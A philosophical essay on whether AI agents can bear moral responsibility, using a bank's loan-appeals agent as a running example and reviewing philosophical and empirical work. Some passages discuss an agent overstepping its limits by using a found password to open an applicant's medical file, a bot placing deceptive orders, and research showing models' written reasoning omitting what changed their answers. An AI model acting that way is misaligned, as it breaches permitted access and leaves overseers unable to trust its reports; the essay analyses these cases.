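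Whether the bank's appeals agent counts as adaptable depends on the level of abstraction. Once the wrapper has stored a loan officer's correction, the agent handles later cases differently. Someone who can see only its letters sees an agent that has adapted, while an engineer who looks inside the language model sees the same fixed calculation as before, applied to a longer text. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between human moral agents and computers. It also discusses whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Choosing a level of abstraction shouldn't be enough to settle that, because a designer who knows how the program works can't escape responsibility by describing it as a customer would see it.

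Floridi and Sanders also define good and evil with a threshold, but this one applies to actions rather than capacities. The threshold is a chosen limit on some of the observed features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the limit, and evil if any action violates it. For a trading bot, the limit might be the number of orders it may place and cancel within a minute, since traders sometimes mislead others about demand by placing orders they never intend to fill. A bot that exceeded the limit once would count as evil, even if a faulty clock caused the violation.

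Floridi and Sanders do not mean this as a judgment of character, though it would sound absurd as one. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, explains why they wanted a broader notion of evil. They started from the traditional distinction between moral evil, such as torture, which human agents produce, and natural evil, such as earthquakes, which they do not. They argued that autonomous programs produce a new, hybrid kind of case. When a bot manipulates a market in a way that nobody intended, comparing the result to an earthquake is odd, but there may be no villain either.

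*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* rejects the separation of moral agency from responsibility on which this view depends. It argues that the idea of a moral agent already includes accountability. For moral standards to govern an agent's behaviour means that the agent should be guided by them and that others should evaluate it by them, and anything subject to moral standards in this way is responsible under them. If this argument is right, a moral agent without responsibility is a contradiction.

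The objection is partly about words. Floridi and Sanders could stop calling the bot a moral agent and call it a source of good and bad actions, which people can evaluate without holding the bot accountable. Brey (2014) recommends a similar change. He thinks artifacts can be "moral factors" in social and material arrangements, and that studying them this way is a sound alternative to calling them moral agents. The term "moral factor" is surely enough for a thermostat, but calling a bot an "agent" when it runs for months and changes its own strategy at least reminds people that it may do things its makers never chose.

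Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü present their view as a continuation of this work, because Floridi and Sanders generalised the notion of an agent and they propose to generalise the notion of responsibility in the same direction. But Floridi and Sanders broadened the notion of a moral agent so that they could say something acts for good or ill without having to hold it responsible. Extending responsibility to such agents is a further step that needs its own argument.

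At the low end of the scale, it seems better to say, as Floridi and Sanders do, that a machine's conduct can be bad without the machine being responsible for it. Suppose that a bot misleads other traders by placing orders and then cancelling them. If the bot is called slightly responsible, a regulator may ask how responsible it is, and whether the firm that runs it is now slightly less responsible. If only the bot's conduct is called bad, the regulator can still ban the conduct, engineers can change the program, and investigators can ask which people should have prevented it. Leaving out the bot's small share of responsibility therefore seems to have no practical disadvantage. It does remove a way to compare machines, since good and evil are all or nothing on this account, but a capacity scale such as Wallach and Allen's can be used for that instead.

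Floridi and Sanders say only that a moral agent need not be responsible, which leaves room for a machine that meets the minimum for responsibility and is then responsible to some degree. A language-model agent is a much more serious candidate than a trading bot. It ranks higher on a scale of capacities, which is a reason to examine those capacities more closely but doesn't establish that the agent meets the minimum.

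## What human responsibility requires that machines may lack

Defenders of the classical approach set a high minimum for moral responsibility. They ask whether a machine has its own intentions, whether it is conscious, and whether its values belong to it or only to its makers. Some think a machine that fails even one of these tests has no moral responsibility at all, however well it does its job.

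### Intentions borrowed from people

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She takes five conditions for moral action from the philosophy of action. The agent must have an inner state made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". Its body must do something, and the inner state must cause it. The act must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone whom it can help or harm.

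The bank's appeals agent meets every condition except the one about inner states. Processes inside a computer cause it to send an email that harms the woman by refusing her a loan again. But Johnson denies that computers have mental states, and adds that even if they had some, they would lack an intending to act that comes from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and have a gun within reach. Only John shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to his intending to act, which she traces to his freedom, though she admits that this leaves human action somewhat mysterious.

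The mystery weakens Johnson's argument. Some computers behave in ways that their inputs don't fully determine, and she answers that nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters. If that is true, she can't justifiably conclude that computers can never be moral agents. Many philosophers also think that people can act freely even if their actions have complete causal explanations. They would look for the difference between John and Jack in how much each man cared about Mary's life.

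Johnson has another argument that does not depend on a theory of freedom. An artifact is "poised" to turn certain inputs into certain outputs because someone designed it that way and someone else put it to use. Soldiers bury a landmine, and years later a child steps on it. Nobody meant to kill that child, but the intentions of the landmine's designers and of the soldiers explain why it was there and why it exploded, whereas no one's intentions explain a falling rock. Johnson says the same about a program that breaks into computers and learns to do it better. Its designer and user may not know how it works by then, but they chose to run that risk. She fears that if people treat such a program as an independent moral agent, they will forget that other people made it and could have made it differently.

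This is convincing for landmines and for the program. It is less convincing for an agent that works out for itself to telephone an applicant's employer, although the agent is still serving the bank's aim. Human employees take many of their aims from the bank too, so taking an aim from someone else can't be enough to rule out responsibility. But the loan officer also cares about other things and might refuse an order because of them. It matters more whether the agent has anything of its own that could lead it to reject the aim.

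Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors reply that people also have to judge one another's intentions from behaviour. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, makes the same point. He writes that nobody can prove that even humans have intentions in the strongest sense, so he requires only behaviour complex enough that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm.

This reply has the same weakness as Gogoshin's argument about motives, since behaviour may be only evidence of an intention. People also have reason to think that other people, but not machines, resemble them inside. Brief behaviour is weak evidence in any case. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman that it intends to look into her complaint, but nothing in the system stores a reminder. For that one sentence it behaves just like an officer who means it, but by the next day their behaviour clearly differs.

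### Sampling and commitment

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one, often partly at random. The model might therefore refuse an appeal one day and approve the same appeal the next. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this kind of random selection is not a decision, and that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

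In Keshet's view, a responsible agent commits itself to what it does. This requires it to regard its actions as its own and to have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks a model's sentences likewise mean something only to the people who read them. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in another conversation, without treating either statement as binding.

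Randomness matters little here. Developers can make a model always output the most probable token, and it would then give the same answer every time without being any more committed to it. Chance may also play a part in human brains without preventing people from choosing. Keshet could accept both points, since he says that freedom consists in authorship, not unpredictability. His case therefore rests on the claim that a model never takes a stand on anything.

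He supports this claim partly by describing how models learn. He writes that they learn to predict the next token in human text during training, and that developers use sampling only afterwards. This describes only the first stage of training. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out, developers then also use reinforcement learning, in which a model typically produces its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that succeed. The results of what a model does can therefore shape what it does later. This shows that "predicting text" is an incomplete description of what the model has learned to do, though not that its words mean anything to it.

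Functionalists, who think that having a mind just means having the right organisation, will say that a description of firing neurons would leave out reasons and commitments too. Keshet answers that the system's states must also be meaningful to the system itself. But functionalists dispute that requirement, so this answer gives them no new reason to change their view.

Part of the question can be tested. On Michael Bratman's account, an intention is a plan that organises what someone does later. Suppose the appeals agent tells the woman that it will reopen her file if she sends her contract. If it does so a week later, even though a manager has since told it to save time, then something in the system has functioned as a commitment. But if the promise was only a line in the wrapper's notes, and deleting that line would have made the agent drop the promise without a trace, it is hard to say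 that the language model had committed itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that the capacities they require for personhood have to last, since people exercise them over a whole life. They doubt that a language model on its own will ever have these capacities, or that the software now built around such models is enough to provide them.

### Whether a responsible agent has to feel anything

Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argues that accountability presupposes consciousness because deliberation and understanding require it. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies", which cannot be autonomous or accountable because they are not sentient. She doesn't think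 an agent must have felt every kind of pain. A man who has never had a burn can sympathise with a burn victim because he has been hurt in other ways, but a machine that has never felt anything has no such experience to draw on.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines helping to build a robot that is a moral agent, without being able to make it conscious. Semler argues that the robot could still have four central capacities.

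A machine without conscious experience could act, because acting requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these need not feel like anything. For example, a traveller who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport for Zurich without any particular experience of that belief.

A robot could also have moral concepts. It might know everything about pain except what pain feels like. It would know that people want to avoid pain, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

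A machine could respond to moral reasons by noticing what matters in a situation, counting it for or against an action, and changing what it does accordingly. Feelings help people do this, but they also mislead them, as when fear or self-interest makes the wrong choice attractive.

Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in the fourth capacity, moral understanding, from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. The list does not mention feelings. The bank's agent would show some of this understanding if it applied a correction about postcodes to schools as well.

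Véliz would say that all this still lacks a small core of felt experience that gives the rest its meaning. Semler answers that people can understand far more about morality than they have felt. They know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine being an octopus. A woman who has sometimes been sad doesn't thereby understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent her for thinking she does. But everyone in these examples has suffered in some way, which is all that Véliz requires. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness and that the argument is somewhat speculative. The argument shifts the burden of proof to those who say that feeling is necessary.

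Semler's last example is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences. It harms someone, explains why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know how being harmed feels. Véliz would deny that it really understands why the act was wrong, so the example is unlikely to change her mind.

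The argument works better for acting on moral reasons than for deserving blame. Someone who blames a friend for a betrayal usually wants him to feel bad about it, and a zombie cannot. Semler accepts that the argument will not persuade those who consider emotion central to responsibility. Philosophers disagree about the role of consciousness even in human responsibility. Neil Levy holds that responsibility depends only on whether information is available for an agent to reason with and act on, and that how experiences feel is irrelevant. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disputes this, while King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, conclude that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it.

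A lack of consciousness is therefore not a decisive objection to machine responsibility. But even if Semler's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that any existing machine qualifies. Semler excludes simple chatbots and expects the four capacities to be hard to build, especially without the feelings that support them in people.

### Values that someone else installed

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even if engineers built a robot with every capacity of a responsible adult, the robot could not be responsible, because of its past.

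They rely on Alfred Mele, who thinks an agent's autonomy depends on how it came to be as it is. In an example from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Ann is a philosopher who has come over the years to value hard work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth was easygoing until the dean hired brainwashers, who gave her Ann's values overnight. The two women now want the same things and reason equally well. But only Ann's devotion to work is her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to shape her values. A theory based only on what people can do now cannot easily explain this difference.

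An engineered robot seems more like Beth than Ann. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) compares design to covert manipulation. If a schemer limits a man's options to different ways of harming his neighbour, the man may still be responsible, because he may really want to do what he does. If the schemer secretly plants the desire to harm the neighbour, the man is not responsible, even though he does what he wants. Designers plant a machine's goals in much the same way, and they have to, because otherwise nobody could rely on the machine to do its job.

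Gogoshin compares a robot's built-in rules with the effects of human upbringing. Sullins uses a similar comparison against Selmer Bringsjord, whose robot PERI held or dropped a globe according to its program. Bringsjord argued that PERI was not free, and that adding a random element would only make it random. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program people too, so by this standard nobody is a moral agent.

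Upbringing does differ from programming. Parents compete with friends and teachers for influence over a child, the child resists, and most parents hope she will one day judge for herself. But these differences don't show that design itself removes responsibility. Parents might pick an embryo likely to have a kind temperament and then, with great skill, bring up their daughter to be honest. She meets people who think honesty is foolish, considers what they say, and stays honest. If she later tells a cruel lie, few people would excuse her just because her parents had planned her character. Her ability to examine the character they gave her seems to matter more than whether they planned it.

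Courtenage argues that a machine able to examine and rewrite its own code would never escape its designers' manipulation, because it would revise the code by standards that came from its original design. But a woman who questions her upbringing also begins with standards she learned from it, so if this argument excuses the machine, it comes close to excusing everyone.

He allows that a very general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, though he can't say how general it would have to be. But a machine isn't free just because its developers control it loosely. If training leaves a model with a bad habit that its developers neither wanted nor foresaw, the habit came from the data or from chance, and this doesn't make it the model's own.

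Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests three further requirements for a machine to have its own ethics: it would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu compares Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 largely by brute calculation using rules that people had supplied, to AlphaGo, which found strategies that professional Go players went on to study. But AlphaGo didn't choose its aim of winning. A machine might similarly find new ways of treating people fairly without having chosen to value fairness. Most people didn't choose to value it either, but they can ask whether they should. Lu thinks that current language models can't meet any of the three requirements, and leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness.

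Mele's example does not quite fit a newly built machine, because Beth had values of her own for the brainwashers to override and a new machine has none. Retraining a machine already in use is much closer to what happened to Beth. This is a problem for Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü, who regard reprogramming as a sufficient response when a machine behaves badly. If a machine ever did have values of its own, reprogramming might be the easiest way to correct it, but it might also destroy part of what made the machine responsible.

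#### Groups of people and robots

Some philosophers propose that a person and a machine working together can form a hybrid agent. A surgeon and a surgical robot might then be responsible as a group for an operation, and the robot would carry some of the responsibility for its part. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that such groups cannot be morally responsible, and that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either.

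The conditional claim is plausible, because even a large contribution to the operation doesn't make the robot a moral agent, just as it doesn't make the anaesthetic one. Denying that the whole group can be responsible is a stronger claim, since people hold hospitals responsible even though hospitals contain many things that are not moral agents. This stronger claim is therefore easiest to accept for groups in which the robot is supposed to be a member rather than part of the equipment.

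### Sullins's three requirements

Sullins goes further than Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors. He thinks a robot could be a moral agent, with rights as well as responsibilities, without being a person. It would have to be autonomous, in the engineer's sense that nobody else directly controls it. People would also have to be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and unable to make sense of that behaviour without assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

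Sullins gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly patients. If it works without direct control, acts in ways that seem deliberate, and understands its part in the health system's duty to its patients, he would call it a moral agent, just like a human nurse. The robot's beliefs about its duty "can be merely apparent", as long as they guide it in dealing with moral problems. Sullins said in 2006 that no such machine was available. He thought people should treat less capable machines in police work and war as they treat guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to the owners.

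The bank's appeals agent comes closer to meeting Sullins's conditions than any machine available when he wrote. It works alone for hours, and the easiest explanation of its behaviour is that it is trying to treat applicants fairly. It may even write that it owes the woman a proper review. But, as with its judgements about harm, it may only be producing the kind of text that people write. Requiring only apparent beliefs was a more demanding test when it was hard to build a machine that appeared to have them.

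Sullins's argument depends heavily on what "understands" means in the nurse example. If the robot only needs to behave as though it understood, the requirement is fairly easy to meet, and the result is close to functional responsibility. If it must really understand, Sullins has not avoided the arguments about intention and consciousness.

### If companies can be responsible, why not machines?

A company has no single mind, yet when a chemical firm poisons a river, people blame the firm as well as its managers. Some philosophers think they are right to. Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and policies allow it to make decisions of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed how a group's decision can differ from what its members want.

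Suppose that three directors must decide whether to release waste into a river. Company policy allows it only if the release is both legal and harmless, and the directors vote on each point separately:

| | Is it legal? | Is it harmless? | Would this director release the waste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

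By majority vote, the company accepts that the release is legal and that it is harmless. Under its policy, it therefore releases the waste, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The company's decision depends on the directors' votes but differs from the one most of them would have made.

List has extended the argument for corporate responsibility to machines, and Courtenage sets out this extension before rejecting it. A company can control its actions, pursue goals and recognise harm because its structure allows it to compare options, its plans set out its goals, and its policies define harm. A machine could have algorithms, stored goals and a model of harm that serve the same functions. If these are enough to make a company responsible without a mind, they should be enough for a machine.

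Courtenage answers that companies, unlike machines, consist of people. Founders design a company for a purpose, but its directors can come to care about the river and change its policies for that reason. A machine has human users and developers, but they are not parts of it, so their freedom doesn't become the machine's.

This reply is hard to reconcile with another of his arguments. Courtenage says that responsibility can't require consciousness, because people blame companies and nobody thinks a company feels anything. But if a company borrows its freedom from its members, it may borrow their consciousness too. Semler notes that companies contain consciousness in this way, and avoids basing the case for nonconscious agents on them. The example of companies thus shows that a responsible agent doesn't need a single unified mind, but not that it can lack minds altogether.

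A small lender could replace its employees and directors with AI agents, one at a time, while keeping its policies and voting rules. On French's view, it might remain responsible after the last person had left, because its structure would be the same. On Courtenage's view, it would stop being responsible unless its machines had a sufficiently general design. In practice, people would probably look for whoever set it up or owned it, which suggests that they had always expected humans to be behind the structure.

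### An adult, a child, a company and an AI agent

A single yes or no is a poor answer to whether any of these agents is responsible. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, looks for ways people might hold machines responsible instead of trying to stretch the definition of an agent. He draws on Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility, which allow an agent to be responsible in one sense but not in another. Tigard admits that the result will differ from the robust kinds of responsibility people ascribe to one another.

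With Shoemaker's three senses, the arguments about intention, consciousness, history and companies suggest this comparison:

| | Attributability: does the act express its own character or aims? | Answerability: can it give its reasons and revise them? | Accountability: is it open to blame, sanction or demands for repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Usually, but not if she slipped or someone manipulated her | Yes, though she may be wrong about her own reasons | Yes |
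| Four-year-old child | Partly: his acts express what he wants, but his values are still forming | A little: he can say why he hit his sister and is learning to think again | Very little: his parents correct him and teach him to apologise |
| Company | Yes, when the act follows from its policies and decisions | Yes, through people who speak for it and can change its policies | Yes: it can pay fines and repair damage, though only its members can feel guilty |
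| Current AI agent | Doubtful: its acts reflect stable tendencies, but these may not amount to aims of its own | Partly: it can give reasons and change its answer, but the reasons may not be the ones that produced it | Not in the sense of deserving blame; people can correct it or switch it off, and its owner usually has to pay |

A company and an AI agent can both give reasons, but when a company answers for something, it usually does so through a person who can mean what they say.

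#### Do models give their real reasons?

Language models give reasons fluently, so answerability looks like the sense of responsibility they best satisfy. But a reason is of little use to the woman at the bank if it had nothing to do with the refusal. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

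These models are now more than a year old, and multiple-choice questions are unlike loan appeals, so the percentages may not apply to an agent in use today. But the experiment shows that a model can give sensible reasoning that omits what changed its answer. The bank's agent might tell the woman that her income was too irregular when the deciding factor was her postcode.

People can also be wrong about why they acted. In a study that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. If answerability required perfect knowledge of one's own reasons, nobody would be answerable.

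The loan officer can do more than explain himself, however. If the woman shows him that he has approved people with incomes as irregular as hers, he can realise that her income was not his real reason, feel obliged to find a better one, and treat the next applicant differently. An agent may withdraw its explanation just as readily, but it might also withdraw a true one if she pressed it hard enough. The bank can give her a more reliable answer than the agent's letter by resubmitting her application with only the postcode changed and seeing whether the decision changes. But it would get that answer by experimenting on the agent, much as it might test a faulty scale.

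#### What functional responsibility includes

Functional responsibility covers the agent's task and some of what makes people answerable, since the agent can report what it did, take an objection into account and change its decision. It also covers the forward-looking part of accountability, because people can correct the agent or take the task away from it.

Functional responsibility doesn't include full attributability, because people can ascribe functional responsibility without deciding whether the agent has aims of its own. It also doesn't include deserved blame. If the agent wrongly refuses the woman a second time, its functional responsibility gives her a reason to demand a review and the bank a reason to change the agent, but it gives neither of them a reason to resent the agent.

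## How responsibility is divided between people and machines

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü write that a machine's responsibility can "by no means reduce the responsibility of engineers", and that manufacturers, maintenance staff and users have responsibilities of their own. Suppose the bank writes into its rules that the appeals agent has functional responsibility for treating applicants fairly. On their view, the agent's responsibility would be added to everyone else's, so the manager who bought the agent would have no less to answer for.

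Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü know that many people fear that if engineers build responsibility into machines, people may hand all of it over and blame the machines whenever something goes wrong. They answer that humans write a machine's ethical rules, so engineering ethics applies to whoever writes them. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that the makers of a powerful and unpredictable technology must anticipate its harms and show that it is safe. These are good reasons to think that engineers have a great deal of responsibility, but they don't show that engineers would have just as much if the machine had some too.

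### What delegation changes

Before the bank had an agent, a loan officer read every appeal and wrote every letter. Now the agent writes the letters and she reads one in ten. If it sends an unfair letter that nobody asked her to read, she is less to blame than if she had written it herself, so delegation has reduced her responsibility. The bank's responsibility has not shrunk, because it still owes applicants fair treatment. It also has new duties, such as testing the agent and deciding whether reading one letter in ten is enough, and the employees who take these on may have more responsibility than before. The claim that a machine takes no responsibility away is therefore plausible for the bank as a whole but not for each person in it. Similarly, an extra reviewer could lower an employee's degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

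Functional responsibility doesn't include deserving blame, so the agent can't take over any of the blame that the manager deserves. This makes the claim that the agent's responsibility doesn't reduce the manager's true almost by definition, but the argument works only if the two kinds of responsibility are different. In 2012, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü presented functional responsibility as a limited degree of moral responsibility, so it is fair to ask whether it reduces the manager's.

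### A hierarchy in which everyone counts

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü compare a machine to a junior member of a hierarchical organisation, and add that the organisation can work safely and ethically only if everyone contributes. In an operating theatre, for instance, the technician who sterilises the instruments ranks below the surgeon, but careless sterilising can kill the patient.

The comparison shows that a minor role can matter a great deal, but it is less helpful for showing that a subordinate's responsibility does not reduce the leader's. Suppose the hospital trained the technician well and checked her work, but one evening she secretly cut a cycle short to leave early. Most people would blame her and hardly blame the surgeon, partly because she knew better. If a machine were like her, its failures would sometimes excuse the people above it. But if a machine can't deserve blame, it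 differs from her in the respect that matters here. A surgeon whose sterilising machine failed without warning may have an excuse even though nobody else is to blame, and saying that the machine had functional responsibility would not fill this responsibility gap.

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü also cite *The Rules*, a statement on moral responsibility for computing artifacts that the computer scientist Keith Miller was drafting with a committee of fifty. Under Rule 1 of the draft they quote, the people who design, develop or deploy an artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with "other people" who do the same, or who knowingly use the artifact as part of a socio-technical system. Under another rule, nobody's responsibility shrinks just because more people become involved.

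These rules assign responsibility only to people, so someone who thinks that machines have no responsibility could accept them. The rules support the view that people keep their responsibility when others share it, but not the view that a machine is one of those others. Rule 1 also covers only foreseeable effects, so it leaves open who is responsible for a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

### Human principals and moral factors

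*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) includes an example in which a care home uses robots to help elderly residents stand up. The robots adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls so hard that it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, and perhaps nobody was negligent in failing to foresee it.

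Porter accepts that no human controlled the robot at that moment or knew what it was about to do. She argues that responsibility still traces back to the people who decided to delegate the task to it. These principals, as she calls them, include the people who hand over the task on the spot and those who earlier designed the system, set its limits and approved it for this use. Tom's injury is attributable to all of them. Porter follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in using "attributability" for whatever makes a person open to moral appraisal, so unlike Shoemaker she doesn't mean that the injury expresses the principals' character.

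Blame is a separate matter. Porter thinks the principals are also to blame if they were negligent, if they weighed the risks without considering moral values, or if their purpose did not justify exposing residents to the risk. The robots spare the staff exhausting work and help the residents to stand, which may well justify the risk. If so, Tom's injury is attributable to several people, but none of them is to blame for it.

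Porter thinks that only humans are responsible for what machines do today, but that this could change. A human delegate sometimes shares responsibility with the person who sent her, and a machine might do so too if it learned to act out of genuine concern for others, though its responsibility would be minimal. Porter does not think that the ability to perform a task and assess the outcome would be enough for even this limited moral responsibility.

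Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, counts any person or thing that helps produce a moral outcome as a moral factor. A speed bump and a traffic officer are both intentional moral factors in safe driving, because somebody meant them to slow cars down. A pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental factor. Once investigators understand what each factor contributed, they can assign responsibility, but only to people.

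Brey has a practical reason for not calling a speed bump a moral agent. People can build, redesign or remove it, but they can't reason with it as they can with a driver. He allows that some machines may explain the moral reasoning behind their decisions and accept criticism of it. He suggests calling these quasi-moral agents, since they would still lack free will and the capacity to feel blame. The bank's agent can explain its reasoning and accept criticism, though not reliably. Brey's "quasi-moral agent" is therefore very close to a machine with functional responsibility, and the remaining disagreement is largely about which name is less misleading.

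Functional responsibility has an advantage when a machine exceeds its instructions. Suppose the bank tells its agent to use only records that applicants have agreed to share, and the agent finds a password in an old email and opens the woman's medical file. Nobody at the bank intended this, so in Brey's terms the agent is an accidental moral factor, like the pothole. But the agent had a job with a limit, could have applied the limit, and went past it. An investigator would want to know why, a question that would make no sense for a pothole.

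Porter could reply that a proxy can exceed its instructions without being responsible for anything. This seems right, and the investigator could also identify the failure from a written specification of what the agent may do. Functional responsibility adds to the two rival accounts a standard for the machine's own conduct, separate from the standards for the people around it. This standard is useful, but it doesn't require the machine to be morally responsible.

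### Whether people blame machines

The rival accounts concern who ought to bear responsibility. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's critics also worry about what people will do once they can blame a machine, and psychologists have begun to test this. Whether people blame machines is a separate question from whether they then blame humans less.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in a preregistered experiment. Each judged two of four stories about accidental harms involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a firm's data. The jurors first learned to ask whether a party had taken reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without it, and whether the harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.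 Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one story.

Most of these jurors never blamed the AI. Among those who did, the amount of fault they gave it was at most weakly related to how much agency or feeling they saw in the AI systems they use every day (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero), so they were not simply treating it as a person.

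Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared a wider range of machines. In a preregistered study, 975 Americans each rated about half of a list of 26 things, which included 14 AI systems. The researchers measured moral agency with two questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One asked how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person. The other asked how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The averages included these:

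| Thing rated | Moral agency (0–100) | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | 9 | Lowest of all |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 23 | Lowest AI system, about level with a crab |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | 55 | Highest AI system, about level with a chimpanzee |
| Adult human | 94 | Highest of all |

People rated ChatGPT about the same as a cat, and they rated all 14 systems far below a corporation. Ladak and colleagues point out that if people ever saw a chatbot or a self-driving car as they see a corporation, they might stop holding its developers responsible. The ratings suggest that people were not close to seeing AI systems that way in 2025.

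These scores are a rough guide to how responsible people think machines are. Half of each score comes from the question about harming a person, and someone could rate a car highly on that question just because being hit by a car is terrible. This may explain why Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, ranked first among the AI systems for its ability to plan and control itself but scored fairly low on moral agency. The participants also didn't rate the human who is supposed to supervise the car.

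In an experiment described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants tended to blame an AI more when they thought it had a more human-like mind. The experiment used real cases, such as racist automatic labels on photographs, and the researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. The finding need not conflict with the weak correlations in the jury experiment, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems people use in daily life, not the ones in the stories.

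People may also call something responsible while regarding it as a tool. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people held AI assistants in cars partly responsible for what happened on the road, even when the assistants only gave advice, but strongly perceived them as tools. This fits the pragmatic approach, on which ascribing responsibility to a machine involves no claim about its mind. It also makes such surveys weak evidence that the public considers machines moral agents.

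### Whether blaming a machine lowers the blame on people

In the first part of the jury experiment, the percentages each juror assigned had to add up to 100, so a larger share for the AI left less for everyone else. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent for deleting the data and put no separate blame on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 per cent but said it could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it.

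Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. Someone who thinks that a company should answer for its AI would expect the company to take over the AI's share. Three jurors had given identical first answers about a leaked manuscript, but they differed widely the second time:

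| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept the other parties' shares in roughly the same proportions. The third blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), the company did not take over all of the AI's share. Many of these jurors only kept the proportions the same, but in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent) the victim or the user ended up with more than a proportional share.

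The trade-off matters outside the laboratory because many American courts use percentages of fault to decide how much each party pays. If jurors could assign 15 per cent of the fault to an AI, the victim might never receive that share, since the AI has no money. The machine's responsibility would then reduce people's responsibility unless the law made somebody else pay its share.

An experimenter can also compare how much responsibility a person gets with different partners. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people, who read about a bank employee processing loans with either an AI or a human teammate. Something went wrong, and the story did not reveal whose fault it was. Participants rated the responsibility of the employee, whom they sometimes imagined to be themselves. The effect size, *d*,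 is the difference between the averages in standard deviations:

| Study | Whose responsibility | Mistake | With AI teammate | With human teammate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Someone else's | Falsification and irresponsible lending | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Someone else's | Filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Their own | Irresponsible lending | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
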